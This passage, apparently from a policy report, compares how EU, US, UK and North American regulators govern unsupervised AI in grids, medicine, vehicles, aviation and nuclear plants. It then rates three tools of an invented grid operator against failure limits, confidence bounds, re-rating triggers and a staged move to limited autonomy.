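A system can be ready to operate unsupervised but have no legal route to permission, or be allowed on the market without evidence that it is ready. Before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, Britain had no licensing scheme designed for driverless taxis, so even a company with Waymo's record on city streets would have had no suitable licence to apply for. In the US, by contrast, a company can sell some kinds of software that recommend treatments to doctors without giving the regulator any evidence that the advice is good.

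A buyer who hears that an AI product is legal, or even approved, should therefore find out what the regulator examined.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Developers can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

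- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. The rule's limit to this one use suggests that lawmakers didn't intend one for other uses. Sharma and Pursiainen also conclude that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

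A learned controller that switches power lines within seconds could therefore be lawful, even though nobody could veto its actions in time. Its overseers could instead review its performance each day, limit the actions it can take, and turn it off if it behaved strangely.

The requirement for a safe stop is harder to meet. If retinal screening software stops, the clinic can refer its patients to a specialist. A grid still needs someone or something to control it after the AI stops, so the developer would in effect have to supply a fallback as well as a stop button. Sharma and Pursiainen point to the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers this in more detail than the Act, including how control passes from the machine to a person and how to verify that this transfer is possible.

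### Which grid software counts as high-risk?

Article 14 applies to AI in electricity supply only if the AI is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the definition in July. Software now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

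The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of how this would work.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Forecasting imbalances between supply and demand, under a person's supervision | No |
| Warning a control room of an impending outage | No |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
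| Analysing road traffic without changing the signals | No |
| Monitoring road traffic and adjusting the traffic lights | Yes |

The third and fourth rows are hard to tell apart. The draft gives another example outside the high-risk class, in which AI detects anomalies in a running grid for an operator to check. A utility could describe the same product either way.

The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also weak. The Commission points out that a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage, because an operator decides what to do. But an operator who believes a false warning might switch loads unnecessarily, and one who has come to rely on the warnings might miss a real problem that the system doesn't flag. The trials with clinicians described earlier show that people often fail to catch bad advice.

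According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the AI is high-risk under this heading only if a government has also designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity". The same controller could be high-risk at one utility but not at a smaller neighbour, even though a failure at the smaller one could spread to the larger.

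The draft's electricity examples don't include a learned controller that switches lines by itself. A controller meant to prevent overloads would probably qualify, because its purpose is to protect equipment. A vendor that sold the same controller as a way to cut costs could argue that it doesn't qualify, but would then have to show that wrong switching couldn't endanger anyone.

Some high-risk AI systems don't need an independent inspection. Of the sensitive uses that the Act lists by name, outside assessors currently handle only biometric systems, so a company selling grid AI would assess its own product. For AI in regulated products, however, *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the AI is high-risk only if product law already requires an outside assessment. A European hospital buying high-risk diagnostic software can therefore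 expect that someone other than the vendor has examined it.

### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale. Companies that sell grid AI will then have only three months to apply it before the rules take effect.

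Many systems will remain exempt for longer. If a vendor lawfully installs the first unit of a grid controller in November 2027, it can sell the same model to other utilities from 2028 onward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

This exemption spares utilities from replacing equipment that already works. But it gives vendors a reason to put off improvements, because a redesign that corrects a rare fault could bring the whole product under the rules. Vendors and regulators will probably disagree about whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

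Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, cars and machinery, which have their own safety laws. Instead, the people who write aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account. EU countries may also let companies test high-risk AI from these sectors in real-world conditions, if the country first sets detailed rules and notifies the Commission. These tests could help developers build the record that regulators want.

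### When medical advice counts as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which tools for health professionals fall outside that category. According to Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a tool must meet four criteria to be exempt:

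1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion depends partly on how urgent the decision is. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device, because a hurried doctor is more likely to accept its answer without checking. A sepsis alarm is a device for the same reason. The early sepsis model that hundreds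 of hospitals adopted before outsiders had tested it would probably count as a device under this guidance.

The FDA and the European Commission make opposite assumptions about urgent warnings. The FDA considers human review less reliable when a warning is urgent, so it believes the software needs more scrutiny. The Commission's draft puts outage warnings outside the high-risk class partly because an operator will review them. The two laws have different purposes, but the evidence on how people handle AI advice supports the FDA's assumption.

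**Advice without FDA review.** The 2026 guidance is more permissive about software that gives a single answer. Such software fails the third criterion because it directs the professional instead of offering options. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A tool could therefore recommend one antibiotic without FDA review if it used only information such as symptoms and previous treatment.

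The FDA recommends that vendors of exempt software describe their data and validation results in plain language. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, includes the usual warning that these recommendations are not legally binding. A language model that checks clinicians' plans, like the one in Kenya, could arguably qualify for the exemption in the US. The FDA would then not check how often the model's advice was harmful, so hospitals would have to measure this themselves.

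### Devices that decide alone, and devices that change

Software that makes medical decisions alone can't use this exemption, because the exemption requires a health professional to review the advice. The retinal screening system IDx-DR instead went through the FDA's "De Novo" process, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The FDA reviewed the company's trial results before allowing sales, and it also set requirements for later devices of the same kind.

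Since 2022, US law has let a company make planned changes to a device without a new application for each one, if the FDA has authorised a "predetermined change control plan" submitted with the device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results the device must achieve.

For example, the maker of a retinal screening system might plan to retrain it for a new camera. The plan could require the new version to detect at least 87 per cent of cases and clear at least 90 per cent of healthy patients on a fixed set of photographs. If the new version passed, the maker could release it. Adding a test for glaucoma would be outside the plan and need a fresh review.

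The FDA's approach handles updates better than the EU's exemption for older systems, because it rewards a company for planning its tests rather than for leaving the product unchanged. This advantage depends on the FDA accepting only plans with demanding tests.

### Driverless cars

In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them to the public. The company supplies the evidence and names the conditions in which its cars can drive. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry passengers. The ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows that the state can withdraw permission for one kind of road without ending the service.

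Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a more explicit safety standard, requiring authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This partly answers critics who object to comparing Waymo with an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, although regulators will find the crash rate of careful drivers harder to measure than the average. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

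The Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but requires them to take over when the car issues a valid request. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives itself. A licensed operator must oversee any journey with nobody who could take over.

### Aircraft and nuclear plants

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed rules for trustworthy AI. The rules cover EASA's levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists a person or works with one, but not level 3, which is for advanced automation. The proposal therefore provides no route to approval for an AI controller that keeps aircraft apart by itself, even if it performs well in trials.

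The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has so far relied on its general safety rules instead of creating a separate approval route for AI. A plant can make some changes without NRC approval, but not, for example, a change that would more than minimally increase the chance that important safety equipment malfunctions. An AI tool that searches documents could easily pass this test, but a neural network that decides when to start emergency cooling would struggle to, because it would be hard for engineers to show how often it might fail. In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications, but these are advice for developers and don't authorise anything.

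### Power grids in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. These standards require companies to staff their control rooms with certified operators, and they make those companies responsible for keeping the grid reliable even when their software is at fault.

The standards still let equipment act automatically. A "remedial action scheme" detects predefined conditions and responds, for example by disconnecting a generator to prevent an overload. The region's grid coordinator must review the design before the owner switches the scheme on. The owner must then test it periodically and analyse what happened each time it operated.

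These rules would be a sensible starting point for learned controllers. But nobody can check a neural network's response to every condition, so the reviewer would also need test results, limits on what the controller can do, and evidence that the fallback works.

New York has begun with the more basic step of finding out what AI its utilities already use. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI. They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The commission is worried about hallucinations, cyberattacks and software that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

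The inventory covers all three functions because the commission defines AI to include systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. But New York's order is an audit, not an approval process. To judge readiness, the commission would also need to know how often each tool is wrong and what happens when it fails.

### Who checks, who reports and who pays

The table compares the main regimes. Liability often depends on national or state law and on the facts of the case, so the last column shows only where a claim would usually begin.

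| Regime | Who supplies the evidence | Who checks it | What companies report after deployment | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk grid AI (from December 2027) | Developer | Developer, with authorities able to investigate | Serious incidents, within two days for major infrastructure disruption | Developer or utility |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer | FDA, for devices that need review | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Manufacturer, hospital or clinician |
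| California driverless taxis | Company | Two state agencies | Crashes, including to the federal regulator | Company, which must have at least $5 million of cover |
| British self-driving cars (full scheme planned for 2027) | Company | Government | Safety information that regulators require | Insurer pays first and can reclaim from the company |
| European aviation AI (proposed rules) | Applicant | EASA or a national authority | Safety incidents, generally within 72 hours | Airline first, for passengers on international flights |
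| US nuclear plants | Plant operator | NRC, for changes that need approval | The most urgent events within an hour | Plant operator, through insurance and an industry fund |
| North American grids | Grid company | Regional coordinator, for automatic schemes | Major disturbances, usually within a day | Grid company, though many states limit claims for power cuts |

If a blackout costs a city $500 million and limits on claims mean the utility has to pay only a small part of that, the utility has too little financial reason to prevent it. Before allowing the utility to run AI unsupervised, regulators then have to demand stronger evidence than it would collect by itself.

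The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by software won't have to prove that the developer was careless, but will generally have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

### Does required approval protect the public?

Supporters of mandatory human approval can argue that it stops a faulty system from repeating a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. It also lets an organisation gather evidence while a person can still refuse a bad recommendation. The case for approval is strongest when mistakes are permanent and the reviewer has time to check, as when a grid operator examines tomorrow's switching plan.

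There is some evidence that human oversight works. Clinicians in Kenya kept more than 40 per cent of harmful recommendations out of their records, although some of that was probably luck. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* therefore goes too far in objecting that the law relies on oversight without any evidence that it works. But it is right that a legal duty to oversee a system doesn't make people good at it. Under Article 14, overseers should be aware of automation bias, yet doctors trained in AI have still followed its errors.

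The EU has also weakened organisations' general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The people who oversee high-risk systems will still need suitable competence and training once the rules for those systems apply.

The more serious objection is that approval can shift blame to someone who had no real control. Suppose grid software gives an operator ten seconds to approve a switching action that takes four minutes to check properly. If the operator approves it and it causes a blackout, the log will record it as the operator's decision. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners. An approval button can hide this problem by making the operator look solely responsible.

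Misplaced liability also makes future errors more likely. Suppose errors in a hospital's software cause $10 million of harm a year, and the vendor could halve that by spending $3 million a year on better testing. If courts hold the approving doctors and their hospital responsible for 80 per cent of the harm, the vendor pays $2 million. Better testing would save it $1 million, which is less than the testing costs, so it has no financial reason to do it. If the vendor had to pay for all the harm, the same testing would save it $5 million.

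If vendors had to pay for all harm, a hospital could understaff its wards and leave the vendor to pay for the results. Each party should be responsible for what it controls. The vendor should answer for faults in the software, the hospital for training and staffing, and the doctor for ignoring a warning they had time to check.

To divide responsibility this way, investigators need to know how the software was built and tested. Once the EU's postponed high-risk rules apply, a company that builds a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI models and other components, giving it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models aren't. A utility that buys an AI agent should ask for similar access in its contract, because after a blackout it may have to show whether its operator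 could have prevented the error.

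## How should a system be rated, and when should its rating change?

Raters should decide which failures matter, and how often each may happen, before they see any test results. The system then gets the highest rating that all of its results support. It loses that rating on a fixed date, or earlier if something that the tests relied on changes. No official body prescribes a procedure for this, but a sound one needs eight steps:

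1. Define the function and the operating conditions.
2. List the failures that could do harm.
3. Set a tolerable rate for each failure before testing.
4. Match evidence to each failure.
5. Test the supervision and the fallback.
6. Record any restrictions that the tests show to be necessary.
7. Assign the rating.
8. Set an expiry date.

### An invented case

Suppose a transmission operator called Norland Grid wants to rate three AI tools. (Norland and all its numbers are invented.) The first forecasts the next day's peak demand. The second suggests plans up to a day ahead for relieving overloaded lines, and staff choose a plan and carry it out. The third switches lines in one zone by itself and makes a decision every five minutes.

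For each tool, Norland records the version, the region, the times of use, the data feeds and how far it trusts the data. In EPRI Journal (2026), Matt Wakefield of EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, says it is well known that many utility data sources, including digital maps, are not fully accurate. Norland's switching controller relies on a digital map, so Norland lists map errors among the things that could make the controller fail.

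The tools do harm in different ways. A demand forecast does harm when it is too low by more than the reserve Norland keeps available. The advice tool does harm only when an operator carries out an unsafe plan it suggested. The controller does harm if it overloads another line or cuts off customers.

Norland can buy emergency power when a forecast is too low, so it accepts one such day in 100, and one miss in every ten spells of extreme weather. An unsafe plan could leave the grid one fault away from a blackout, so the limit is one plan in 1,000. A dangerous switching command could black out 400,000 homes. Norland will accept that about once in ten years, which at 105,000 decisions a year means about one decision in a million. Its managers shouldn't set this last limit alone, because customers would suffer most of the harm from a blackout. The regulator should approve it, and Norland should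 publish all the limits before testing.

| | Demand forecasts | Congestion advice | Automatic switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1 day in 100; 1 in 10 spells of extreme weather | 1 unsafe plan carried out in 1,000 | 1 dangerous command in 1,000,000 decisions |
| Evidence | Five years alongside the old method | Shadow trial, then simulator exercises with operators | Six-month shadow trial, then tests of the checker and fallback |
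| Results | 6 misses in 1,826 days; none in 30 extreme spells | 30 unsafe plans in 3,000; operators accepted 20 of 100 planted errors alone and 2 of 100 with a simulation | No dangerous commands in 52,000 decisions; checker missed 4 of 200; fallback failed 3 times in 40 |
| Rating | Ready | Moderately ready | Not ready |
| Restrictions | None beyond the stated conditions | A separate simulation of every plan | Trials only |
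| Expires after | 12 months | 6 months | – |

**Demand forecasts.** The tool missed six times in 1,826 days, which supports a miss rate below about 0.65 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. It had no misses in 30 extreme spells, which by the rule of three supports a rate below 10 per cent in such spells. The old method, which Norland keeps as the fallback, missed three of the same spells. Norland also cut the tool's data feed 20 times, and each time the old method's forecast replaced the tool's on the operators' screens. The tool meets both limits, so it is ready.

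**Congestion advice.** The shadow trial shows that 1 per cent of the plans are unsafe, but not how many of those the operators would carry out. To find out, Norland hides 100 unsafe plans among a much larger number of sound ones in its training simulator. Operators who rely on their own judgement accept 20 of the unsafe plans, so about 0.2 per cent of all plans would be unsafe and carried out, which is twice the limit. When operators first run each plan through a separate network simulation, they accept two, and the rate falls to 0.02 per cent. Allowing for sampling error in both measurements raises the estimate to about 0.08 per cent, which is still within the limit. The advice also helps operators, who fix 376 of 400 simulated overloads with it and 352 without it.

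Norland should treat anything it adds to the operating conditions because of the test results as a restriction. Adding the simulation would therefore make the tool "moderately ready" rather than "ready". If Norland wants to rate the tool and the simulation together as a new system, it has to test them on new cases.

**Automatic switching.** The shadow trial shows only that the rate of dangerous commands is below about 1 in 17,000, and that bound is nearly 60 times the limit. Norland hoped that a separate checker with fixed rules would bring the rate under the limit. The checker let through 4 of 200 dangerous commands, so even if it and the controller failed independently, the combined rate could be as high as 2.6 in a million, which is still above the limit. They don't fail independently, because all four misses came from one wrong entry in the map that both use. The fallback, which returns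 control to conventional equipment, failed in 3 of 40 tests, although Norland had required it to work 99 times in 100.

### Doubt, disagreement and self-interest

A three-category rating hides a lot of uncertainty. If the forecast had missed one of the 30 extreme spells, the upper bound would have risen to about 15 per cent and the tool would have lost its "ready" rating. Norland can show how close the result was by publishing a confidence statement with the rating, such as "below 10 per cent in extreme weather, with 95 per cent confidence; limit 10 per cent". This statement accounts only for sampling error, so somebody still has to judge how likely it is that the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

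Raters may also disagree. Suppose two raters assess the same 50 systems and give 35 of them the same rating. Agreement of 70 per cent sounds good, but if each rater calls 60 per cent of the systems moderately ready and splits the rest equally, they would agree on 44 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this effect:

(0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.46

The raters achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance agreement. Publishing their reasons would show whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much risk is acceptable. More testing can settle only disagreements about the evidence. Until the raters agree, Norland should use the lower rating. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove them right, since raters with similar training may overlook the same problem.

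A developer that rates its own product has a reason to rate it too highly. In *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, a study of software that drafts clinical notes, Frost reports that untested marketing claims and limited real-world testing often undermine a hospital's choice of vendor. Buyers are not neutral either, because the team that chose the product usually wants the project to go ahead.

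The regional coordinator's review of automatic schemes on North American grids, described earlier, helps with this problem. A draft of the standard, NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2015), explains that the review reduces conflicts of interest arising from business relationships between the companies involved. The coordinator can also see how one scheme might interact with others nearby. Specialist laboratories could do some of the testing. Huffman's *TAIGR* (2025) describes a programme at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory to find and reduce the risks of AI in grid management.

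Independent reviewers still depend on the company for much of their data, and a company that picks and pays its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. Norland's regulator could choose the reviewer, and the reviewer could write some of the test cases. Neither measure would help much if too few people understand both power grids and machine learning.

### Cognito: is the utility prepared?

Two published tools help organisations decide whether to adopt AI, but neither would replace Norland's tests. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes Idaho National Laboratory's tool for electric utilities. In the first phase, a utility rates how well it runs its present operations, picks a use of AI from a catalogue, and scores what would happen if the AI failed. In the optional second phase, it considers data, money, staff, regulation and objectives, then makes a detailed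 plan and chooses safeguards.

The catalogue rates each use by consequence and maturity. Demand forecasting has moderate consequences and is "Ready Now". Autonomous grid control has the highest consequences and is a "Future State", typically at least three to five years from widespread use. Both labels fit Norland's results. Norland's congestion advice is harder to rate, because one catalogue entry covers both AI that recommends actions to control-room operators and AI that acts without oversight.

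The utility scores the consequences by giving each of nine kinds of harm, including injury, lost service and damaged equipment, 0 to 5 points and adding them up. A total of up to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high. Like an average, the total can hide a severe harm. A tool that could get a maintenance worker killed might score 5 for safety, 4 for reputation, 3 for cost and 0 for everything else. Its total of 12 would make it low risk, so it would not need the deeper risk analysis that the workbook requires for medium and high risks.

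Cognito has no pass mark. The utility reviews its own answers to the questions and goes ahead if the gaps are few and minor, or fixes them first if they are serious. Many of the questions are excellent, such as when the AI should stop and alert people, who may switch it off, and what the worst result of a complete failure would be. Norland could use them in its first, second and fifth steps.

But Cognito doesn't require a measured error rate. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO*, the online version, the first phase gives a utility enough insight for a go/no-go decision. That may be reasonable for deciding whether to start a project, but the utility can make that decision before anyone has tested the product.

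Jones and colleagues report no validation study. They follow one anonymous utility through the first four steps. The utility found two problems before building anything. Its data were scattered across several systems, and its company agreements didn't authorise the ChatGPT-based approach it had planned. A careful project manager might have found the same problems without Cognito, and the study has no comparison case that could rule this out.

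### The Deployable AI Index: one number for a hospital

Jhpiego, a health organisation affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, reduces the decision to a single number between 0 and 1. In Jhpiego's *The Deployable AI Index*, users score eight factors from 1 to 5 and convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Purpose, people, process and performance make up readiness. Protection (security and privacy) and reliability make up safety. Economics covers the cost and whether the funding will last, and friction covers how hard the system is to fit into existing work. The formula is:

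index = readiness × safety × economics / friction

Readiness is the geometric mean of its four factors, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. Safety is the lower of its two scores, and friction runs from 1 to 2. If a system fails a minimum requirement, its index is zero. An index of 0.25 means the system is ready for small pilots, 0.5 for limited rollout and 0.75 for full production.

These thresholds are hard to apply, as shown by Jhpiego's own example, in which a district hospital wants software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Readiness is 0.515, safety 0.5, economics 0.125 and friction 1.75, which gives an index of about 0.018. That is less than a tenth of the 0.25 needed for a small pilot, yet Jhpiego calls the system pilot-ready. The hospital also scores 2 for process, and elsewhere in the same document a process score below 2.5 blocks a pilot.

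Multiplying so many fractions also makes high scores very rare. A system that scores 4 out of 5 for everything, with a correspondingly low friction of 2 out of 5, gets an index of only 0.34. To reach 0.75, it would need about 4.7 for everything. Scoring errors compound too, so if readiness, safety and economics each come out 10 per cent too low, the index will be 27 per cent too low.

The pilot in the example is too small to show with confidence that the software meets the 85 per cent minimum for detecting tuberculosis. The software detected 88 per cent of cases in a pilot with 200 local patients, which Jhpiego counts as meeting the minimum. But even if all 200 patients had tuberculosis, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 83.5 to 92.5 per cent, and with fewer cases it would be wider. None of the eight factors directly measures how much harm a missed case or a false alarm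 would do.

Jhpiego has a good rule for uncertain scores, though. Users can enter a range for a factor and calculate the index at both ends. If the two results fall in different stages, they place the system in the lower one until they have more evidence. Norland could use the same rule when a confidence interval includes its limit.

Jhpiego says the index has not yet been empirically validated, and that researchers still need to find out whether systems scoring below 0.2 fail more often. It also suggests that vendors score themselves and use the result to show clients that their products are deployable. Until someone tests the index, a hospital will probably learn more from the eight separate scores than from the total.

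### What should trigger a new rating?

A rating describes the system the raters tested, so it can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, a preprint by Lipskiy and Flowerday, argues that the governance of health AI still centres on developing models, validating them locally and checking compliance once. Norland instead lists its triggers in advance.

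| Trigger | Example | What Norland does |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The vendor retrains the demand forecast | Keeps the old version until the new one passes the tests |
| Changed inputs | A large data centre opens, or the weather service changes its model | Repeats the forecast tests on recent data |
| New users | A group of newly qualified operators joins the control room | Repeats the planted-error test with them |
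| Incident | An operator carries out an unsafe plan, at Norland or at another company with the same tool | Suspends the advice until it has found the cause and rated the tool again |
| Near miss | The simulation rejects many more plans than usual | Investigates, and suspends the advice if the rate has risen |
| Worn-out fallback | The staff who maintained the old demand forecast retire | Restores and retests the fallback, or lowers the rating |

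Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already do something similar if they sign the European Union's code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they must reassess the risks before a significant update. Before releasing a model, they must also set out what will trigger an evaluation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

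Near misses give earlier warning than accidents because they are much more common. Norland's advice tool produces about 1,000 plans a month, of which about ten are unsafe. If the true rate hasn't changed, a month with 20 or more unsafe plans should occur only about once in 290 months, so Norland can set its trigger at 20 and have few false alarms. It would wait far longer for a warning if it counted only the unsafe plans that operators carried out, since it expects about one of those every five months.

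A fallback can become less accurate while the AI is working well. If the AI forecasts well for two years, Norland's staff may not update the old method to include the new data centre. The old method would still switch on when the AI failed, but its forecasts would be wrong. Norland should therefore regularly check the old method's accuracy, as well as whether it switches on.

### Expiry dates and fast-changing models

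An expiry date catches gradual changes that don't set off any trigger. The current North American standard for automatic grid schemes, NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023), requires a new evaluation at least every five years. That may be often enough for fixed rules, but a vendor could retrain a learned model many times in five years. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the Cognito assessment about once a year or when considering a new use. Norland's forecast rating lasts 12 months and its advice rating six, because the advice depends on operators' habits as well as the software.

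Ratings may still lag behind the technology, because a vendor can replace a model before Norland has finished testing it. Norland can refuse updates until the tests are complete, but it will then run an older model that may have a fault the new version corrects. There may not be time to test urgent security fixes fully, so Norland needs a short emergency test for them and a fallback in case the updated version fails.

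Shorter expiry periods limit how long an outdated rating can last, but they don't make evidence any faster to collect. Norland took five years to observe 30 spells of extreme weather. It could run a new forecasting model on the stored data from those years in an afternoon, but the result would be misleading if the vendor had trained the model on the same days. Operators' reactions to new advice aren't in any archive, so Norland has to repeat its exercises with them. If it has to do this too often, staff may start to treat renewal as a formality.

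### From a shadow trial to limited action, and back

Norland's switching controller can still make progress. Engineers correct the map, give the checker its own measurements and rebuild the fallback. They then run another shadow trial, which covers four months and about 35,000 decisions with no dangerous commands. The fallback also works in all 300 tests. These results support a rate of dangerous commands below about 1 in 11,500, which is still far from one in a million.

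Instead of waiting for decades, Norland can reduce the harm that the controller could do. It gives the controller access to a single substation, in calm weather only, and limits it to four switching actions an hour. Separate equipment enforces these limits. The worst command could now cut off 2,000 homes instead of 400,000, so Norland can tolerate more frequent errors. If it accepts one dangerous command in 10,000 decisions, the expected harm per decision is half of what it would have accepted for the whole zone:

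Whole zone: 400,000 homes × 1/1,000,000 = 0.4 homes

One substation: 2,000 homes × 1/10,000 = 0.2 homes

The new shadow trial already meets this limit without the checker. But it can't show how the network responds to the controller's actions, so an operator approves the first 200. If those go well, the controller is moderately ready to operate unsupervised at that substation.

Norland also writes down in advance that the controller will go back to a shadow trial if a single dangerous command gets past the checker or a single handover to the fallback fails. Any operator on shift can make the change immediately, without asking a manager. Moving forward again takes much longer, because Norland has to find the cause, test the correction and assign a new rating.

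A good record at one substation doesn't justify using the controller across the zone. If Norland extended it to ten similar substations, a shared fault could cut off 20,000 homes at once. To keep the expected harm the same, the limit would have to fall to one dangerous command in 100,000 decisions. Supporting that limit would take about 300,000 decisions without a dangerous command. A single controller would need almost three years to make that many. Ten would need only about 15 weeks, but their results would not be independent because they would run the same software in much the same weather.
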